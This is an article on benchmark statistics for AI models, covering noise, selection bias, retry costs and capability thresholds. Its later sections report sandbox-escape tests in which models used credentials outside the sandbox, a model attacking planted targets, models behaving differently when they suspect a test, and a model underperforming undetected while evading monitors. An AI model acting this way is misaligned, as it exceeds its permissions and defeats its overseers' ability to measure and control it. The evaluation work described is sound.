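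In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install a standard set of Python data science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that write lean code, while a loose one favours models that use heavy tools well. Both are reasonable things to test, but scores from the two settings are not comparable.

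The 6-point gap is well established, but it is less certain where extra resources start to make tasks easier. If the p-value of 0.40 refers to the 2-point rise, the standard error of such a difference was a little over 2 points, and the rise of almost 4 points above 3× would have a z of only about 1.7. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models, although the size varied.

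The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with each increase, but the total gain was 1.54 points. Under the Beta model, run-to-run noise gives such a difference a standard error of about 1 point, so the result is suggestive at best.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. The 3-point figure allows for differences in resources, but a larger gap can still be luck. Wang's rule requires a gap of about 10 points to tell apart two models that score about 50% on one run of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. More runs would reduce that noise but would not correct for one model having had more memory.

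Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify, for each task, a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the attempt. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions. Anthropic also suggests running agents at several times of day and on several days, because it has noticed that success rates change with the time of day. It has not measured this effect, which may come from busy servers responding more slowly.

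### Scaffolds, providers and missing tasks

The scaffold can affect a score more than memory does. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. A difference that large could reverse the order of most neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Epoch AI suggests a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the most a model can do, so the two kinds of score do not belong in the same ranking.

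Prompts and temperatures mattered much less on GPQA Diamond. Four widely used testing programs use different templates for its questions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences were not significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated a single setup.

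An open model's score can also depend on which company runs it, because many companies offer the same model and some run it better than others. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs, and found that scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or incomplete replies. Others rejected requests because of rate limits, and one did not receive the requested level of reasoning effort, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. These faults were worse for newer models, so a tester who compares a month-old model with an established one may underestimate the new one.

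Even the software interface between the tester and the model can have a large effect on scores. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on *τ-bench* between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

Sometimes the models being compared did not attempt the same tasks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23 and 71% if it solved them all. Pairing by task avoids this problem, as long as the tester counts only the tasks that both models attempted.

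### The best of many results is partly lucky

Suppose the tester tries ten equally good prompts with model B and reports the best score. If each score has 2.5 points of independent run-to-run noise, the best score will be almost 4 points too high on average, which is as large as B's lead over A.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
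| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 30 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points |

The same bias arises when someone picks the best of several checkpoints, temperatures or scaffolds. Developers usually try many versions of a new method but run the baseline only once, so the bias favours the new method.

When prompts really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise is still 2.5, the best of ten will typically score about 6 points above the average. The expected share of that lead that is real is

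3² / (3² + 2.5²) = 59%

so the winner is probably about 3.5 points better than the average prompt. Running it again gives an unbiased score on the same 200 tasks. The prompt may still suit those tasks in particular, so a fairer test chooses the prompt on one set of tasks and measures it on another.

Choosing among benchmarks causes a similar problem. If a new model is no better than the old one and a tester compares them on 20 unrelated benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons corrects for this. With 20 benchmarks, the required z rises from 1.96 to about 3.0. The correction works only if the tester counts every comparison, including those left out of the published report.

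### A re-evaluation of reasoning gains

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked published gains that were open to all of these errors. Many research teams had further trained small open models on mathematics and reported higher scores on AIME 2024 and similar tests. They often used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

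The original evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, between 1 and 64 answers per question, and maximum reply lengths from about 3,000 to about 33,000 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with the same hardware, software and settings, using 20 random seeds. Scores on AIME 2024 still varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The researchers describe some of this variation as a standard deviation, but independent attempts at 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges.

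Changing the temperature also moved scores, by up to 15%. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8%.

In the standardized tests, most models scored well below their published results. For models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the gains on AIME 2024 fell entirely within the original model's own range of scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning added little or nothing significant to such models, which had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. The models trained with reinforcement learning also scored significantly lower on AIME 2025, a newer set of questions, which suggests that developers had tuned them to the older set. Gains from supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up better.

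A gain smaller than the spread between single runs can still be real, because an average over many runs is far more precise than one run. The re-evaluation could also have missed small gains. With ten runs of each model on 30 questions and scores around 30%, run-to-run noise alone would hide a gain of less than about 5 points. The study is therefore good evidence against the large gains some teams claimed, but not evidence that the true gains were zero. It also tested small models from early 2025 and found exceptions, including OpenReasoner-Zero, which kept its performance.

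Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also recommend comparing models at each one's best temperature, but searching for that temperature can reintroduce selection bias. If a tester tries eleven temperatures on AIME 2024 with ten runs of each, the best average will be about 3 points too high even if temperature makes no difference. This raises both models' scores equally if both get the same search, but biases the comparison if only one does.

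### Small gains can matter

A gain of a few points can be important. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the failure rate. In log-odds it is a gain of 0.71, the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently, raising the success rate per step from 96% to 98% raises the chance of finishing the job from 44% to 67%.

Gains near the ceiling are harder to confirm. By Wang's rule, a rise from 50% to 67% is significant with about 33 tasks, but a rise from 96% to 98% needs about 370. On the 200 tasks in the running example, the second rise would mean solving 196 tasks instead of 192. Even if the better model solved every task the other solved plus four more, an exact sign test would give a p-value of 12.5%.

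Wrong answer keys have a large effect in this range. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that goes from 96% to 98% has eliminated every failure it could. If another 1% of tasks have lax graders, some of the model's successes don't show that it solved the task.

Small gains that appear on several benchmarks can also add up to strong evidence. Wang recommends calculating z for each benchmark and combining them:

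combined z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the weight of benchmark i, and 1 is a sensible default for each. If B beats A by the same margin on four unrelated benchmarks, each with a z of 1.15, the combined z is 4.6/√4, or 2.3. Luck would produce this about 2% of the time, although none of the four results is significant by itself. The calculation requires the tester to include every benchmark, whether its result is good or bad. It also overstates the evidence if the benchmarks overlap.

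Small gains can add up over time in the same way. If a series of models starts at 50% on a 500-task benchmark and each of the next five releases adds 2 points, no single gain would be statistically significant, but the total gain of 10 points would have a z of about 4.5.

### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's safety tests of November 2026 gave Claude models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The rates were 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference of only 0.2 points, compared with 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

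Testing whether these percentages differ requires knowing how many scenarios they come from. Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic evaluation of this kind. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built on 26 flawed sandboxes, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The earlier percentages may not come from these scenarios, so the next table uses several possible scenario counts. Its z values are from unpaired tests.

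| Independent scenarios | z for 3.1% against 3.3% | z for 3.1% against 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 1,700 | 0.3 | 29 |

The improvement on Mythos 5 is significant in every row. The row for 26 covers the worst case for related tasks, in which all scenarios that share a sandbox have the same result. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is far too small to be meaningful. It would amount to three or four cases out of 1,700, and confirming it would take about 30,000 scenarios by Wang's rule, or twice as many without pairing.

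Siren's results include a small difference that may be real. Anthropic counts a model's use of outside resources as misaligned when the model had no reasonable authorization. 杨 gives rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. On 1,700 scenarios, 0.6% and 1.6% are about 10 and 27 cases, which gives a z of 2.8 for the difference. This 1-point gap is much stronger evidence than B's 4-point lead in the running example because rates near 0% are much less noisy than rates near 50%. The true z is probably lower, though, because these are the lowest and highest rates in a group of models and many scenarios share a sandbox.

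The choice of measure and the prompt also affect the comparison. The recent models still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but a reader who saw only the misaligned cases would think they almost never did. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its rules, and an instruction to stop and report when access was insufficient, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. For the recent models, the rate dropped to about 2% or less. A tester who gave that description to only one of two models would find a large and highly significant difference between them, even though they might behave identically given the same prompt.

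Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rate of misbehavior will be lower than its rate in real use. Adding scenarios of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

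## Decide what a middling score supports

Even with a margin of error and a result for each task, a 50% score supports different answers for people with different decisions to make. A company may want to hand work to the model, a safety team may want to rule out a dangerous ability, and a forecaster may want to predict what the next model will do.

### Relying on the model

A model that solves half of a benchmark is unreliable on such tasks in general, but it may be reliable on some of them. Suppose the success rates in the running example follow Wang's Beta model and the tester runs each of the 200 tasks ten times. The model will solve about 35 of the tasks in all ten runs. On an eleventh run it will probably fail one or two of those 35, because its average success rate on tasks it has solved ten times out of ten is about 95%.

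It takes many attempts to show that a model is more reliable than a middling score suggests. If its true success rate is p, it has a p^n chance of succeeding n times in a row. Solving p^n = 0.05 for n gives the number of consecutive successes a tester needs to be 95% confident that the true rate is above p.

| Success rate to establish | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
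| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the requirement for 99% from 299 attempts to 473.

The attempts should also cover the ways people might word the request. An average success rate of 95% could mean that every wording fails one time in 20, or that one wording in 20 always fails. Using a new wording for each attempt tests for both problems, and rerunning the wordings that failed distinguishes between them.

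Users bring new tasks, so they need to know in advance which kinds the model handles reliably. Task length is a weak guide. By the logistic formula that METR uses, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is rough because the logistic curve fits very easy tasks badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which automated attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful help, adjusting their approach as it answers. When the attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n.

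Averages for single attempts can make a model look safer than it is under repeated attacks. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If attacks were independent, it would resist 100 in a row 81% of the time, but 1,000 in a row only 12% of the time. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

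### Paying for retries

Failures matter less when a program can check each answer cheaply, because the user can keep trying until one passes. The first attempt always costs something, and with probability 1 − p the user is then back at the start. The expected number of attempts, E, therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each attempt costs c,

expected cost per success = c/p

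Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for publishing this figure next to the success rate. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, gives two examples from its hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
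| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Both success rates look low, but many criminals could afford either sum. Irregular would count such challenges as practically solved.

These figures are averages, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about three times the average, or 175 attempts and $667 for the first challenge. The estimates are also uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 24 attempts would give the 4.16% rate. If those 24 attempts were the whole sample, the 95% interval for the cost of the second challenge would run from about $200 to $5,400.

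The cost also depends on when the tester stops a failing attempt. In the second challenge, failures ran for up to 1,000 steps and cost about $42 each, while successes averaged $7. If every success cost less than $15, stopping each attempt at $15 would cut the expected cost from $965 to about $350 with the same model.

Applying c/p to a benchmark's average is misleading. At $1 per attempt, a 50% score means that each solved task costs $2 in the first run, but further runs only help on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. The next table shows what happens when the model retries each of the 200 tasks until it solves the task or reaches a limit.

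| Most attempts per task | Beta model | Half always solved, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 solved for $200 | 100 solved for $200 |
| 10 | 165 solved for $705 | 100 solved for $1,100 |
| 100 | 189 solved for $2,250 | 100 solved for $10,100 |

Under the Beta model, the first 65 extra tasks cost about $8 each and the next 24 about $65 each. The expected cost of solving every task is infinite, because too many tasks have success rates close to zero. On the split benchmark, all the money spent on retries is wasted.

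If checking each answer also costs v, the expected cost per success is (c + v)/p. A $1 attempt with a 5% success rate costs $20 per success when checking is free, but $520 when an expert spends $25 worth of time checking each answer.

The check also has to be accurate. If a checker wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 1%, this is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 50% for a task it solves one time in a hundred.

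Retries don't help when a failure does lasting damage, such as sending money to the wrong account. Irregular makes the same point about attackers. A criminal who tries thousands of targets can ignore most failures, but a government-backed team attacking one well-defended system may alert the defenders with its first mistake. That team's chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the cost.

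### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Safety testers need evidence that a model can't succeed at a task even with skilled help, and a 50% score doesn't provide it. This differs from what a company needs when it relies on a model to succeed nearly every time.

Even one genuine success on a hard task shows that the model has the ability in some form. Breaking into a secure computer, for example, takes a long series of correct steps, which a model does not get right by luck. The success rate measures how often the ability appears with one particular prompt and scaffold, and it may be higher with better prompts or tools.

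Better elicitation can raise scores substantially. According to a listing on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that enabling two settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. If an attacker tripled the success rate on Irregular's second challenge and halved the cost of an attempt, the expected cost per success would fall from $965 to $161.

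A score of zero is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how many attempts the tester made and what they cost. If n attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n, by the same calculation as for reliability. The expected cost per success is then at least a third of what the tester spent. A challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 would probably cost an attacker over $3,300 with the same setup, while one that the tester abandoned after $2 might cost less than a dollar. Irregular regards a rise from 0% to 1% as crossing a likely capability threshold, but a tester who stops after 20 attempts will usually record 0% at either rate.

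**How large a margin to leave.** Suppose a safety team considers a 50% success rate on some set of tasks dangerous, and believes that outsiders could triple the odds of success. Outsiders could then turn a measured rate of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) into 50% (even odds). If the odds might also double before the next test, a measured rate of 14% (odds of 1 to 6) could reach 50%. With 200 tasks, luck can easily lower a score by 4 points, so the team should start to worry at about 10%.

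This assumes that every task has the same success rate. If some tasks are far too hard for the model, the same change in odds moves the score less, so a smaller margin is enough.

### What companies do near the line

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in a margin of this kind. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an earlier "alert threshold" for each. The alert is meant to come early enough that a model will not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google says it is cautious partly because outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than Google put into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to try much harder than it does.

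When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but the margin then depends on the judgment it was supposed to protect. ConductAtlas reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

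METR built a margin of time into its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by covering the risks from the next six months of development as well as those from the model itself.

OpenAI took precautions before it was certain that a model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (methods for using a vulnerability to attack a system), but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. It placed them below Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to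 Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A fixed pass mark would have been little help in judging Astra from its test scores. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, all in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. With 20 tasks, the 95% interval for Astra's score is roughly 21% to 60%.

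The drop from 100% to 39% fits the suspicion that answers had leaked, although the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Either way, a model that scored well below 50% met OpenAI's highest danger threshold. Other evidence also counted, including expert-led tests in which Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not commit to particular tests or scores. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety when a model has passed one. One way to reach the AI research threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research.

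In November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" that condition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets a METR investigation as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the investigation estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. That interval spans the threshold, and the policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be.

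Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Fixed numbers would leave less room for dispute, but a different prompt, scaffold or grader could still move a model across a threshold. A quantitative threshold therefore also needs rules for how hard to try to elicit the capability and what to do when the score's uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

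### When a few successes mean little

Occasional successes do not always show real ability. On a four-option question, random guessing has a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Leaked answers can raise the success rate further. If a grader passes 1% of failures, those errors could account for more than half of the recorded successes at a 1.7% success rate.

Models can also cheat. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, another hacking evaluation, and added tempting targets in the surrounding computer system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If such an attack gave a model the answer, the grader would record a success that was evidence of a different hacking skill, not the one being tested.

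These objections are easy to check when successes are rare, because someone can read every successful attempt. An expert who finds a valid exploit among 60 attempts has shown that the model can write one. Failures are harder to interpret, because a low score might reflect deliberate underperformance. Astra could underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, although OpenAI found this ability mainly by instructing the model to use it.

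### Predicting the next model

A forecaster may expect the next model to solve the tasks that the current one solves about half the time. A small set of results published by METR seems to support this. The results cover two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart, on the public tasks in METR's suite that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
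| Local research | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Faster answers to Rust coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fix a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

All three tasks in the range from 25% to 50% rose to at least 86%, but two of the three tasks that Opus 4.5 never solved rose almost as far. If a task's starting rate made no difference, the one task of the six that didn't improve would be a never-solved task half the time, so the table is almost no evidence that tasks with middling scores improve first.

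The selection also exaggerates the gains. Four of the six tasks come from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and leaving out tasks that Opus 4.5 always solved removes most of the tasks on which Opus 4.6 could have done worse.

The starting rates are uncertain because METR typically makes about eight attempts per task. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all eight attempts 17% of the time, so some of the tasks that scored 0% may already have been near the threshold. For a task with two successes in eight attempts (25%), the 95% interval runs from 7% to 59%.

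Progress looks slower across METR's whole suite. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, and METR's fitted curve for the newer Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 63% on such tasks. Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 80% requires the time horizon to grow by a factor of about 5.5 if the curve has GPT-5's slope, or 10 if it has Opus 4.6's. That would take 9 to 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

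Those are averages over tasks of the same length, so the success rate could rise faster on a task that the older model really solved half the time.

The size of the next improvement is even harder to predict. On the new exploit test, the log-odds of success rose by 1.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 83%. On five-hour tasks, they rose by about 0.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

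In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about a working week, though on a newer set of tasks.

The results that Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed would allow a much better test of whether tasks with middling scores are the next ones that models solve reliably. For each pair of successive models, a researcher could use half of the older model's attempts to sort the tasks by success rate, then compare the other half with the newer model's results. If the newer models usually solved the middling tasks reliably but still never solved the tasks that had scored zero, a middling score would be useful for predicting which tasks the next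 model will solve reliably.

### What to report

Readers can make these decisions for themselves if a report on a benchmark result states:

- how many tasks the benchmark has, which ones the tester left out and why, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training
- how many attempts the model made at each task, what they cost, and how much the tester spent on tasks that the model never solved
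- every prompt the tester tried, the score with each, and how the tester chose the one behind the main result
- how the grader works, how many replies it could not read, and how often it disagreed with a person who checked a sample
- the exact model version, scaffold, tools, temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on time and memory, with any older models rerun under the same conditions
- the confidence interval, and whether it allows for the choice of tasks, variation between runs and the choice of prompt
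- the result of every attempt at every task, in a file that others can download.
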